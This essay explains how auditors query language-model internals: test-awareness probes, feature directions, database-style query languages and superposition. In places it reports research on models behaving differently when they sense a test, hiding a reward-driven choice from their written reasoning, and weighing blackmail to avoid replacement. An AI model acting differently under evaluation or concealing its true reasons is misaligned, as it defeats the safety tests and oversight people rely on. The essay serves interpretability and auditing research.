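# Querying the features and concepts inside trained AI models for auditing

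## What an auditor might ask of a trained model

A large language model learns by adjusting billions of numbers until it predicts text well, and the finished numbers are unlabelled. Developers choose the training procedure but not what the model learns from it, as Barez, Wu and colleagues point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). Mechanistic interpretability is the research field that tries to find out what a model has learned by studying its numbers. Its methods interest auditors, the people, teams or AI agents who investigate whether a model has undesired behaviour, knowledge or objectives. An auditor can write a query, which is a question about the model's internals in a fixed form, paired with a procedure that returns an answer. How closely this can resemble a database lookup depends on how the model stores what it has learned.

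An auditor might ask whether a model represents that it is being tested. Safety tests assume that a model will act in ordinary use as it did in the test, which is false if the model distinguishes the two situations and acts differently in each. The easiest check is to look for remarks about evaluations in what the model writes, including any reasoning before its answer. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared this check with a simple classifier that read the models' internal numbers. They gave six openly downloadable models 1,000 prompts each from an honesty benchmark, sampled three responses per prompt, and had another language model score every response from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (the response adapts strategically to the test). For every model, at least 93.9% of responses scored 0. Yet the classifier could separate benchmark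 prompts from real users' prompts in all six models.

The classifier separated the two sorts of prompt imperfectly. Given one of each, it ranked them correctly a little over 70% of the time or better at the model's best-performing layer, compared with 50% for guessing. The benchmark prompts also differed from the users' prompts in topic, style and length, although the researchers had built the classifier from matched prompts that differed only in how they framed the situation. The experiment does establish that the text is a poor stand-in for the internal signal, because the correlation between the two scores across individual prompts never rose above 0.19.

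Training or filtering can also remove mentions of testing from a model's text. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to add type hints (optional notes on what kind of value a variable holds) to their Python code more often in test-like settings. They then resampled the models' written reasoning until no detectable mention of testing remained. The models still used type hints more in test-like settings, one by 7.0% and a smaller one by 65.3%.

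Counting a model's actions instead of relying on its words also doesn't help much, since a test score may be too high or too low. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) summarises an OpenAI study in which six models respected warnings less often in a test than in roughly comparable real use, possibly because they misjudged what the test was measuring.

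Prompts, responses and actions are behavioural evidence, which an auditor can collect with black-box access, meaning access only to a model's inputs and outputs. Internal evidence comes from the model's stored and computed numbers and requires white-box access. Behavioural evidence covers only the inputs somebody tried, and many different internal procedures could have produced the same behaviour. Internal evidence can narrow down the procedure, but it can be hard to verify. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, acknowledge that nobody can observe a model's true belief about being in a test, so they could only check whether their internal measure moved as expected when they made the inputs more or less test-like. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability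 Needs Philosophy*, call the opposition between the two kinds of evidence misleading. Researchers usually use odd behaviour to decide what to look for inside a model, and they judge an internal part's role by altering it and observing what the model then does.

### From text to vectors

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, and the model turns the last layer's output into a probability for every possible next token. Training sets the model's weights, which are numbers that stay the same for every prompt. An activation is the list of numbers the model computes at one layer for one token, so activations change with the prompt.

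Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design in which every token has a running list of numbers called the residual stream. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes it as a communication channel shared by the model's components, each of which reads the list, computes something, and adds its result back. Attention components bring in information from earlier tokens, while feed-forward components work on one token at a time. A feed-forward component multiplies the list by one table of weights, applies a simple non-linear function, and multiplies by a second table to get the result it adds to the stream. *Emergent Specialization* (2025) defines neurons as the individual entries between the two multiplications.

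*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies a model with 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. A 100-token prompt produces 3,200 residual-stream activations in this model, one per token per layer, or about 13 million numbers. Researchers often read the activations at the last token because each token in such a model can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token's activations can draw on the whole prompt.

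A list of 4,096 numbers is also a vector, an arrow in a space with 4,096 axes. A direction in that space is an arrow of length 1. In an example with only two axes, the activation might be (3, 4) and the direction (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives how far the activation reaches along the direction, which here is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. Along the direction (0.8, −0.6), the same activation reaches 3 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.6 = 0. If the first direction stood for "the text is in French", the 5 would measure how strongly the model represents French at that token, which neither axis measures alone.

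Heidari and colleagues obtained their direction from 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair presented a task as coming from a real user, and the other presented it as coming from an evaluator. For each pair, they subtracted the activation for the evaluator prompt from the activation for the user prompt. They then averaged the 16 differences and scaled the result to length 1. This procedure assumes that models store properties as directions, which is called the linear representation hypothesis. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) rightly labels it a working assumption. A lot of evidence supports it, but Huang, Yeh and colleagues (2026) note in *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* that some features do not seem to fit.

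### Concepts, features and regularities

A concept is a property that a person can name, such as "the text is in French" or "this is a test". A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the model represents, whether or not anybody has a name for it.

Researchers use "feature" in several senses. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds it applied to single neurons, directions and parts of larger circuits, and attributes this to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. Williams and colleagues add that some writers use the word for something inside the model, while others use it for the property of the input that this internal thing represents. Philosophers call the internal thing the vehicle and the property it represents the content. In these terms, a feature is a content, and a direction is one possible vehicle for it.

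A model's features may not match human concepts. Huang and colleagues mention that chess-playing systems have yielded some concepts that people recognise and others specific to the machine. An auditor starts with human concepts and must find out whether the model has anything corresponding to them. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) takes up Freiesleben's definition, under which a part of the model represents a concept if it both becomes active when the input contains the concept and, when altered, changes the concept's role in the model's prediction. A plausible label can easily be wrong, as when a part that responds to coffee also responds to coffins.

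A regularity is a rule or mechanism that the model has learned, by which some features produce other features or an output. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by Anthropic, for a random odd number, and it always gave one. When they added a line of code to its instructions implying a reward for even numbers, it almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The regularity here is the rule that leads from a feature the model might represent, "even numbers earn a reward", to an even answer. An auditor could find that feature without learning the rule. Researchers call the connected parts of a model that carry out such a rule a circuit, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines as a subgraph of the network that implements a specific algorithmic function.

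### Four kinds of query

Auditors' questions about internals fall roughly into queries of presence, inventory, comparison and cause.

In a presence query, the auditor names a concept and asks whether it is active at a given place. For example, the auditor might ask whether the model represents, at the last token of a particular prompt, that it is in a test. The direction from the 16 pairs gives a number, and the auditor has to decide how large it must be to count as a yes. The auditor also has to think of the concept beforehand.

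With an inventory query, the auditor drops that requirement and asks what is active at a given point. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about *A Midsummer Night's Dream*, for which the inventory might include Shakespeare, literature and nature. The paper uses a catalogue of 16,384 entries for one of Google's Gemma models. The catalogue was produced without human labels by a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild activations from a few catalogue entries at a time. An inventory can also be written in prose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained one language model to describe activations in words and another to rebuild the activations from the description. They applied the pair to a staged scenario in which Opus 4.6 could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. Opus declined, and its written reasoning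 contained no suspicion of a test. But the descriptions of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", although nobody had asked the describing model about tests.

A developer who has just retrained a model will want to know what the new model represents that the old one does not. Heidari and colleagues answered a narrower version of this query, for one concept, using the Olmo models, whose makers publish copies from several stages of training. The copies from before any instruction training already separated test prompts from user prompts, and the separation improved after the first round of that training. The direction that separated the prompts also changed. Cosine similarity is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles. Between the earliest copy and the later ones, it was 0.72 for the smaller model and 0.83 for the larger,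 while among the later copies it was at least 0.998. The open-ended version of the query is much harder because it requires an inventory of what each model represents and a way to match the entries.

An auditor usually wants to know, in the end, what caused a model's output. Huang and colleagues give the example of a model that screens job applications. The model may represent an applicant's demographic group, but that does not show that the group affected its recommendation. To find out, the auditor has to change the feature and see whether the output changes. In the odd-number experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description of one activation so that "reward" became "penalty", converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the running model at a single token. Odd answers became more common, and the effect was larger than that of a change in a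 random direction. Because the edit concerned only the reward, this is decent evidence that the model's representation of the reward influenced its choice, though the researchers call the model's behaviour on this prompt brittle.

Unlike reading activations, changing them can disrupt the model. When Heidari and colleagues pushed activations towards the test side of their direction, models wrote about testing more often, by 0.2 to 1.5 points on the four-step scale in the models where the effect was clear. But at some strengths and layers, Qwen3-32B returned nothing. When a model is that far from normal operation, its output is weak evidence of what the feature ordinarily does.

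### What a database would offer

Someone who asks a personnel database for every employee in Lyon can rely on four guarantees. The records exist before the query and do not change because of it. Names are stable, so "Lyon" refers to the same office today and next month. The answer contains every matching record. If the query returns no result, the database holds no such employee. A trained model offers none of these guarantees outright, but they are a fair standard for judging the methods that auditors use on models.

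A trained model comes closest to a database in having fixed records. Its weights are as fixed as any table, but they contain no row for Shakespeare, and the activations in which a Shakespeare feature might appear exist only once somebody runs a prompt. An auditor can run a large collection of text and store the activations as records of a sort, but how to divide them into entries remains unsettled. Dictionary methods return more and finer entries or fewer and coarser ones, depending on the experimenter's settings. Williams and colleagues doubt that one true division exists and would choose among divisions by how well they support explanation, prediction and intervention. On that view, the records are fixed only after the auditor has chosen how to divide the activations.

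Every neuron has a fixed layer and position, but knowing them isn't enough to know what the neuron represents. A person or a language model assigns labels such as "French" after looking at examples, and these labels can be wrong. Further training can also move the feature a label describes, as it moved the test direction in the Olmo models, so labels from an earlier version of a model need checking before anyone relies on them for a later one.

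For now, it seems that an auditor cannot get a complete list of a model's features. A presence query covers only the concept the auditor named, and a catalogue covers only what the learning procedure picked up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that the gaps in what sparse autoencoders cover can be unpredictable. An auditor also cannot count the missing features, because there is no independent list to compare against.

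A negative result is the one a safety auditor would most like to trust. It may mean that the model lacks the feature, but it may equally mean that the feature sits at another token or layer, or takes a form that the method cannot detect. Heidari and colleagues found an example in Nemotron3-49B, one of the six models they examined. When they read only the last token, the test direction worked in the earliest layers and then did no better than chance. When they averaged over all the tokens of the prompt, they could separate the two kinds of prompt in the middle layers. An auditor who had looked only at the last token in those layers would have reported that the distinction was absent.

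All four guarantees would be easier to approach if each neuron stood for one concept, an arrangement researchers call a local representation. In a distributed representation, each concept uses many neurons and each neuron serves many concepts, an idea that Barez and colleagues trace to work by Geoffrey Hinton and others in 1986. A row of six lamps can illustrate the difference. In the local scheme, lamp 1 lights up for French and lamp 2 for poetry, so anyone with the key can read the row. In the distributed scheme, French lights lamps 1, 4 and 6, while poetry lights lamps 2, 4 and 5. Lamp 4 lights up for both, so an observer needs the pattern across the row to tell which is present. Six lamps can represent far more than six concepts this way, but the patterns overlap. Language models mostly resemble the distributed scheme, so an auditor has to find the patterns before looking anything up.

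## Query languages for weights and activations

Database researchers have designed languages for querying a neural network's neurons, its weights, and the function it computes from inputs to outputs. Every network has these, so querying them doesn't require a search for patterns. The languages can give precise answers about a network, but only to questions phrased in those terms.

### DeepBase

Sellam, Lin and colleagues (2018) described an early system of this kind in *DeepBase*. They had noticed that many researchers were writing the same analysis from scratch. Each measured whether any neuron's activity in a network correlated with a property that people can recognise, such as "this word is a noun". The team looked for the code behind eleven such publications and found it for six. Every analysis took at least several hundred lines, and the scripts could do little more than repeat their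 own paper's experiment. DeepBase replaced them with a declarative interface like that of SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The user describes the result they want, and the system works out how to compute it.

The user gives DeepBase a trained model, a dataset, one or more groups of neurons (also called hidden units), a set of hypothesis functions and a measure of association. A hypothesis function is a program that processes the same text as the model and outputs one number per symbol. The paper's main example is a network that completes SQL queries character by character. To test whether any neuron detects the keyword SELECT, the user writes a function that outputs 1 for each character of that keyword and 0 for every other character. DeepBase runs the network on the dataset, records each neuron's activation at each character, and computes how closely those activations match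 the function's outputs. It returns a table of scores that the user can sort or filter.

The measure can be a correlation, which scores neurons one at a time, or a classifier that predicts the function's output from a whole group of neurons. The classifier's success rate is the group's score, and the weight it gives each neuron is that neuron's score. This weight depends on which other neurons are in the group, so users who group the neurons differently can get different scores for the same neuron.

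The computation grows with the number of symbols times the number of neurons times the number of hypotheses. A small network with 128 neurons produces 3.1 gigabytes of activations on a text of 6.2 million characters. To save time, Sellam and colleagues designed DeepBase to store the hypothesis functions' outputs for reuse, train the classifiers for all hypotheses together, and stop once the scores had settled. It ran up to 72 times faster than a standard Python version and at least 100 times faster than a version inside a conventional database. These figures are now mostly of historical interest, since the layer studied in the speed tests had only 500 neurons.

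False positives are still a problem. A user can easily compare 100,000 pairs of neurons and hypotheses, and some pairs will match by chance. DeepBase therefore includes a follow-up test on altered inputs. Suppose some neurons seem to detect conjunctions, and the input is "He watched Rick and Morty." The test replaces "and" with "or", which is also a conjunction, and separately with "chicken", which is not. If the neurons track conjunctions, the second replacement should change their activations more than the first. This is a better check than a high correlation, but it doesn't show whether the rest of the network uses those neurons.

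DeepBase also relies on the user to write the hypothesis functions. A function for SELECT takes a line or two of code, and existing parsers and labelled datasets can supply functions for grammar or for objects in images. For other cases, Sellam and colleagues describe writing suitable functions as an open area of research.

### One network, two views

DeepBase returns statistical scores that depend on the dataset. A group of database theorists has instead developed languages based on formal logic, whose answers depend only on the network. *Query languages for neural networks* (Grohe, Standke and colleagues, 2024) starts with the example of a table of employees and salaries. A user can look up Anne's salary, but can also ask how many people earn less than Anne or whether any two people earn the same. Running a network on one input is like looking up Anne's salary, and the theorists wanted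 to ask the other kinds of question about networks too.

These query languages are for feedforward networks, which are simpler than transformers. A feedforward network is a weighted graph whose nodes are the inputs, neurons and outputs. Each connection between nodes has a weight. A neuron multiplies each incoming value by the weight of its connection, sums the results and its own constant, called the bias, and then applies a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. The network is also a function that turns input numbers into output numbers. Many different graphs can compute the same function, so a question about the graph and a question about the function can have answers that seem to conflict.

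A network with two neurons is enough to show this. Let x be a job applicant's test score, and let g be a group marker that is 1 for members of some group and 0 for everyone else. The neurons and the output are:

- h1 = ReLU(x + g)
- h2 = ReLU(x − g)
- y = h1 + h2

An auditor who wants to know whether group membership affects the output could query the graph for neurons with a connection from g. The answer is both of them, since g enters h1 with weight 1 and h2 with weight −1. The auditor could also query the function, by comparing y for the two values of g:

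| x | y when g = 0 | y when g = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |

When x is at least 1, both neurons are active, so h1 adds g, h2 subtracts it, and y does not depend on the group. When x is 0.5, changing g from 0 to 1 makes x − g negative, so h2 outputs 0 and no longer cancels the g in h1, and y rises from 1.0 to 1.5. An auditor who relied on the graph query might conclude that the group always affects y, while one who tested only applicants with scores above 1 might conclude that it never does.

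### Querying the graph with FO(SUM)

First-order logic builds statements from "and", "or", "not", "for every" and "there is". FO(SUM), which theorists use to query graphs, adds sums to this logic. Its variables stand for nodes, and a query can look up weights, do arithmetic with them, compare the results, and add up values over any set of nodes that a formula defines. Grohe (2026) points out in *Query Languages for Machine-Learning Models* that without sums, the logic cannot even express that the weights entering a node add up to the weights leaving it. Sums also let a user define counts, averages, minimums and maximums. For example, adding up 1 for every connection in the two-neuron network gives the number of connections, 6.

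The same operations can compute the network's output. A neuron's value is ReLU applied to its bias plus a weighted sum of incoming values, which FO(SUM) can express. For a network with a known number of layers, a user can nest these expressions until they reach the output. An auditor could therefore use FO(SUM) to query what parts of the network do on a given input, for example to list the neurons whose removal would change the output by less than some tolerance.

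Grohe gives a query that finds useless connections, meaning those whose removal leaves the output unchanged on a given input. In the two-neuron network, at x = 2 and g = 1, the output is 3 + 1 = 4. Removing the connection from the group marker g to h1 lowers the output to 3, and removing the one from g to h2 raises it to 5, so neither connection is useless by this definition. But removing both gives 2 + 2 = 4, the original output, because the two effects cancel. The query is correct about single connections, but an auditor who concluded from it that the group marker affects this output would be wrong.

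### Querying the function with FO(R)

In FO(R), variables stand for real numbers, and a symbol F stands for the network's function. FO(R) is a black-box language because it gives no access to neurons or weights. The auditor's question about applicants with a score of at least 1 becomes "for every x, if x ≥ 1 then F(x, 0) = F(x, 1)". This statement is true, but it would be false without the condition x ≥ 1.

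In a looser version, Grohe calls an input ε-irrelevant if changing it, with all other inputs held constant, never changes the output by more than ε. If g can only be 0 or 1, its largest effect on y is 1, which occurs at x = 0, so the group marker is ε-irrelevant only if ε is at least 1.

FO(R) can express many of the questions people ask about automated decisions. Grohe and colleagues use it to express robustness, which means that small changes to an input produce only small changes in the output, and counterfactual explanations, such as the smallest change that would have got a rejected applicant a loan. Verification researchers already write many of their requirements as formulas of this type. Arenas, Barceló and others have developed related logics for models whose inputs are all yes-or-no values, such as simple decision trees. Grohe discusses these logics as languages suited to discrete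 models. They can handle any number of inputs, while an FO(R) formula has to fix the number in advance.

### What each language can express

FO(SUM) and FO(R) can each express queries that the other cannot. An auditor cannot use FO(R) to find out whether the first hidden layer has more than a million neurons, since two networks that compute the same function may have first hidden layers of different sizes. To compare the languages fairly, Grohe and colleagues look at model-agnostic queries, which have the same answer for any two networks that compute the same function.

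For networks with a known number of layers and inputs, FO(SUM) can provably express every FO(R) query that uses only linear arithmetic, which multiplies variables by constants but not by each other. This is surprising because variables in FO(R) range over all real numbers, while those in FO(SUM) range over a finite set of nodes. The proof relies on the fact that a ReLU network computes a piecewise linear function, which consists of finitely many straight or flat pieces.

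The two-neuron network shows roughly how this works. Let D be the value of y at g = 1 minus its value at g = 0. As x increases, D can bend only where a neuron switches on, and the weights can be used to calculate these points, which are x = −1, 0 and 1. D is 0 at x = −1, 1 at x = 0 and 0 at x = 1. It is linear between these points and stays at 0 outside them, so a few calculations with the weights determine D for every x. With more inputs, the bends become surfaces that divide the input space into cells, and most of the difficulty in the proof is in defining these cells within FO(SUM).

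For networks of known depth, FO(SUM) can express the integral of the network's function, which Grohe and colleagues prove FO(R) cannot express. An auditor could use this integral to get the network's average output over a range of inputs.

If the depth is unknown, the only model-agnostic queries FO(SUM) can express are trivial ones, which have the same answer for every network. This is because an FO(SUM) formula can reach only a limited distance through the graph, and a connection can be replaced with an arbitrarily long chain of extra nodes without changing the function the network computes. Grohe and colleagues compare depth to a database's schema, the description of its tables and columns that a user needs before writing a query. I think this limitation matters little in an audit with white-box access, where the number of layers is known.

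### Recursion and intractable queries

*Recursive querying of neural networks via weighted structures* (Grohe, Standke and colleagues, 2026) removes the dependence on depth by adding recursion, so one short query can run a feedforward network of any depth. In its language, IFP(SUM), a user can define a value for each node in terms of the values of other nodes. Every value starts as undefined, and the system applies the definition repeatedly, filling in the values it can each time. In the two-neuron network, the first pass fills in x and g, the second h1 and h2, and the third y. The process must stop because a value never changes once it is filled in.

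Theorists regard a query as tractable if its computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size, which they call polynomial time. FO(SUM) queries easily meet this standard, and computers can do much of the work in parallel. IFP(SUM) queries may not, because recursion can produce enormous numbers. For example, starting from 2 and squaring at each step along a chain of 40 connections gives a number with about 330 billion digits. Grohe and colleagues therefore define a restricted version, scalar IFP(SUM), in which a query may not multiply two recursively defined values or divide by one. These queries run in polynomial time and can still evaluate a network of any depth.

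For some very simple questions, no efficient method is known. One is whether a network with one input and one output ever outputs anything other than 0, which FO(R) expresses as "there is an x with F(x) ≠ 0". Grohe and colleagues prove that this question is NP-hard when the depth has no limit, so a polynomial-time method for it would also solve a large family of problems that have no known polynomial-time method. Their proof starts from a standard problem in that family, deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. They read the binary digits of an input between 0 and 1 as such a choice and construct a network that checks the formula. An earlier hardness proof needed networks with many inputs.

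This matters for auditing because many safety questions have the form "is there any input on which the model does this?" Checking whether retraining has changed a network's function anywhere is one example, since it amounts to asking whether the difference between the old and new networks' outputs is ever non-zero. But NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and a particular trained network may be much easier. The non-zero question is also tractable for any fixed depth and number of inputs. This is only partly reassuring, because the computation needed to reason about real numbers rises steeply with the number of variables, and a statement about all possible inputs needs a variable for each of the network's inputs.

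Even with recursion, IFP(SUM) still cannot express some queries that a computer can answer quickly, such as whether a network's output at input 1 is an even whole number. The language has no variables that range over numbers, which limits what it can do with very large numbers. If the weights stay small even after merging neurons that compute the same thing, scalar IFP(SUM) can express every model-agnostic query that a computer can answer in polynomial time.

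Grohe and colleagues leave transformers to future work. A transformer is also a graph with weights, so extending the graph view seems feasible. The results that rely on the network being piecewise linear are harder to extend, because attention multiplies activations by one another and so is not piecewise linear.

### LARQL

*LARQL*, an open-source project active in 2026, offers SQL-like commands for transformers, including models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. It copies a model's weights into searchable files. Users can then browse the contents, add or delete facts, compare two versions, and turn the edited files back into an ordinary model.

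LARQL's records are neurons in the feed-forward components, which it calls features. Its files for Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, contain about 348,200 features over 34 layers. For each one, the files hold the weights that determine which vectors activate it, along with information about the tokens its outgoing weights favour. The project presents these records as the edges of a graph of facts. In the repository's example, the command DESCRIBE "France" returns "capital → Paris" at layer 27 with a score of 1436.9, "language → French" at layer 24 with a score of 35.2, and a few others. The relation names come from sorting the neurons into 512 types and from a separate file of labels.

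This kind of browsing uses the stored vector for a word to find neurons whose incoming weights match it, then reports which outputs those neurons promote, all without running the model. In a running model, the vector that reaches layer 27 has passed through the earlier layers and picked up information from other tokens, so it may be quite different from the stored one. A neuron that matches "France" in the stored weights might hardly activate when somebody asks the model about France.

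The repository offers only weak evidence that its records correspond to what the model uses. The entries for France carry the tag "probe", and the project describes its file of labels as confirmed by probes, but this supports the names given to neurons more than their role in producing answers. Another command, INFER, runs the model and gives "Paris" a probability of 97.91% after "The capital of France is", but the model would give that answer however it had stored the fact. The project also demonstrates inserting a new fact, that a man called John Coyle lives in Colchester, by allocating a neuron at layer 26. If the edited model then answers correctly, that shows a neuron can hold a fact this way, but the model's original facts may be stored differently. The repository's benchmarks for browsing measure speed. The repository also warns that browsing gives noisy results for GPT-OSS, a model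 with weights stored at 4-bit precision, and recommends INFER for that model instead.

LARQL's own commands would allow a more direct test. A user could delete the Paris record, run the same prompt again, and compare the result with the effect of deleting random neurons from the same layer. If deleting the record greatly weakened the Paris answer but left other answers unaffected, that would be good evidence that the model relied on that neuron. If the Paris answer did not weaken, that would suggest that the model did not rely on the neuron or that it also stored the fact elsewhere. Divinci AI's *LARQL*, a modified copy of the project, adds tools for editing facts and making models unlearn them, which makes it more important that the records correspond to the model's behaviour.

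### Defining a symbol for deception

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model represents that it is deceiving a customer. In DeepBase, the auditor would need a hypothesis function that outputs 1 wherever the model is being deceptive. No parser supplies one, so someone would first have to decide which replies count as deception and label them. In FO(R), the auditor would have to define deception using only the network's numerical inputs and outputs. In LARQL, the auditor could type DESCRIBE "deception", but the neurons it returned might relate to texts about deception rather than to anything the model was doing.

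FO(SUM) has no symbol for deception either, but the theorists allow extra weight functions, which attach a number to each node. They use one to represent the network's input. An auditor could use another to represent a direction, such as the test direction that Heidari and colleagues built from 16 pairs of prompts. A sum over the neurons then gives the strength of the feature. In the two-neuron network at x = 2 and g = 1, the neurons have the values 3 and 1, so the direction (0.6, 0.8) gives 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. The auditor could then ask whether the strength exceeds some threshold on this input, or whether any input makes it do so.

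The answer would be exact about the direction, but its accuracy about deception would depend on how well the direction represents deception. If the examples used to find the direction differed in tone as well as honesty, the query might be measuring tone, and nothing in its logic would reveal the mistake. Single neurons can serve as symbols without this work, but they are poor ones because a neuron usually responds to several unrelated concepts.

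## Why neurons cannot serve as the entries

DeepBase scores neurons and LARQL lists them, so both are most useful if each neuron has a single meaning. In a distributed representation, like the six lamps, a single meaning belongs only to the pattern across many neurons. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) contrasts such networks with filing cabinets and computer databases, which keep a literal copy of every item. In a distributed network, an inactive pattern does not exist anywhere. The network can recreate it only because learning has adjusted the connections between units. Every connection helps to store many patterns, so no item has its own location in the network.

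One benefit is that the same number of units can encode a feature more accurately. Suppose a fixed number of units encode the position of a dot, and each unit switches on when the dot is inside its own circular zone. Large, overlapping zones locate the dot better than small ones, because a moving dot crosses more boundaries and so changes the pattern more often. The gain is larger for features that take more numbers to describe. An edge in three-dimensional space takes six, and doubling the radius of the zones makes its code 32 times as accurate. But this works only if few features are present at once. If many dots are close together, each zone contains several of them, and different arrangements produce the same pattern.

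Distributed networks also generalise without an extra mechanism. If a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, the changed connections also affect similar patterns, so it becomes more likely to infer that gorillas like onions. If it later learns that gibbons and orangutans don't, further changes link liking onions only to the part of the pattern that distinguishes chimpanzees from other apes.

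These benefits make the network harder to read and edit. An auditor who removed the fact about chimpanzees would probably also change what the network concludes about gorillas. Hinton and colleagues call this side effect interference when the items are unrelated. A designer could prevent it by giving every item a pattern at right angles to all the others, but the network would then lose its automatic generalisation.

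### Neurons with several meanings

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that Gurnee and others documented in 2023 in the Pythia models, a family of openly available language models. Gurnee's team trained classifiers that used only a few neurons at a time. In the early layers, they found single neurons whose activity distinguished a compound word from other word pairs containing one of its parts. The same neurons also responded to unrelated sequences of words, so anyone who tested only those pairs would have mislabelled them as compound-word detectors. The sum of three neurons' activations separated one compound almost perfectly from the other combinations the team observed, so the information was in the neurons' combined activity.

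Some neurons do seem to have one meaning. In the middle layers of language models, researchers found neurons that detected French text. Switching one off raised the loss, a measure of prediction error, by 8% in a model with 70 million weights, but by only 0.2% in a model with 6.9 billion. An auditor who found the French neuron in the larger model would have a fair detector for French, but would learn little about how the model processes it.

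A neuron's label is also easy to get wrong. People often label a neuron by finding a common theme in the examples that activate it most strongly. Shi and colleagues cite 2021 work by Bolukbasi and others, who applied this method to random directions and found coherent themes about as often as for trained neurons.

### Features as directions

The usual alternative to a neuron is a direction. Stated more fully, the linear representation hypothesis is that an activation is approximately a sum of directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature:

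activation ≈ strength 1 × direction 1 + strength 2 × direction 2 + …

The hypothesis has a strong version, which covers every feature, and a weak version, which covers only some. Barez and colleagues find support for the weak version because simple classifiers detect many concepts along single directions, and adding a direction to an activation can change behaviour in the expected way. They also report substantial evidence against the strong version, including features that need more than one dimension.

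*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives a reason to expect networks to represent features as directions. Most of a network's computation is multiplying by weights and adding, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature in one step if the feature is a direction. Features represented in other ways would usually take several layers to pick out.

These directions need not line up with the axes. In the residual stream, nothing in the transformer's design favours one set of axes over another. An engineer could rotate every vector in the stream, adjust the weights to compensate, and get a model that behaves identically, even though each component of the vectors would now mean something different. Feed-forward neurons are more promising because the non-linear function acts on each one separately, which encourages features to align with neurons during training.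 Elhage and colleagues stress that this does not guarantee alignment.

A rotation can make neurons polysemantic without losing information. Suppose French text gives two neurons the values (0.71, 0.71) and poetry gives them (0.71, −0.71). The first neuron responds equally to both. The two directions are at right angles, so reading a poem's activation along the French direction gives 0.71 × 0.71 − 0.71 × 0.71 = 0. If rotation were the only problem, an auditor who found the right directions could read every feature exactly. The model would also be limited to 4,096 features in a space of 4,096 dimensions, because at most 4,096 directions can all be at right angles to each other.

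### Five features in two dimensions

A model can exceed this limit through superposition, which means storing more features than there are dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) classes it as a subtype of distributed representation. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in a very small network, whose task was to compress a list of feature strengths, x, into a shorter list and then recover the original. The network computes

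x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of the weight matrix W is one feature's direction. Multiplying x by W adds up the directions of the active features, each scaled by its strength. Multiplying the result by Wᵀ takes its dot product with each feature's direction. The network then adds a constant for each feature, b, and applies ReLU to produce x′. Training adjusts W and b to make x′ as close as possible to x, with larger penalties for errors on more important features.

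The result depends on sparsity, the share of inputs in which a given feature is absent. With five features and two dimensions, the network represented only the two most important features when all five were always present, and their directions were at right angles. At 80% sparsity it represented four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it represented all five, in directions that formed a pentagon.

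In a pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a reading along one returns 0.31 when only its neighbour is active at strength 1. The remaining directions are 144 degrees apart and return −0.81. ReLU removes the negative readings, and a constant of −0.31 would remove the small positive ones:

| Feature | Reading, only 1 active | After constant and ReLU | Reading, 1 and 3 active | After constant and ReLU |
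|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| 3 | −0.81 | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |

When only one feature is active, the network outputs the correct feature, but at too low a strength. When features 1 and 3 are active together, the output contains neither of them and instead contains feature 2, which is absent from the input. A better readout would not fix this, because features 1 and 3 together produce exactly the same activation as feature 2 alone at strength 0.62.

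The arrangement is worthwhile when features are sparse, because such collisions are then rare. If each of five features is independently absent 90% of the time, two or more are present in only 8% of inputs, compared with 26% when each is absent 80% of the time. The network also needs a non-linear function to filter out the interference. When Elhage and colleagues removed ReLU, the network never represented more features than it had dimensions.

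### The cost of a query

Language models have thousands of dimensions, so the overlaps are much smaller, but there can be far more of them. Suppose a model has activations with 4,096 entries and stores a million features in random directions. At some token, 64 of the features are active, each at strength 1, and an auditor reads the activation along every feature's direction.

Two random directions in this space typically overlap by 1/√4096, or about 0.016, and the overlap is as likely to be negative as positive. The reading for an inactive feature is the sum of 64 such overlaps. Because they partly cancel, their sum typically grows with the square root of their number, so the noise is about √(64/4096) = 0.125. If the auditor counts any reading above 0.5 as a hit, an inactive feature is a false hit only when its noise exceeds four standard deviations. The chance of that is about 0.00003, or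 about 32 false hits over a million features. The 64 active features have readings close to 1, so nearly all of them pass. The auditor gets a list of about 96 features, a third of which are wrong.

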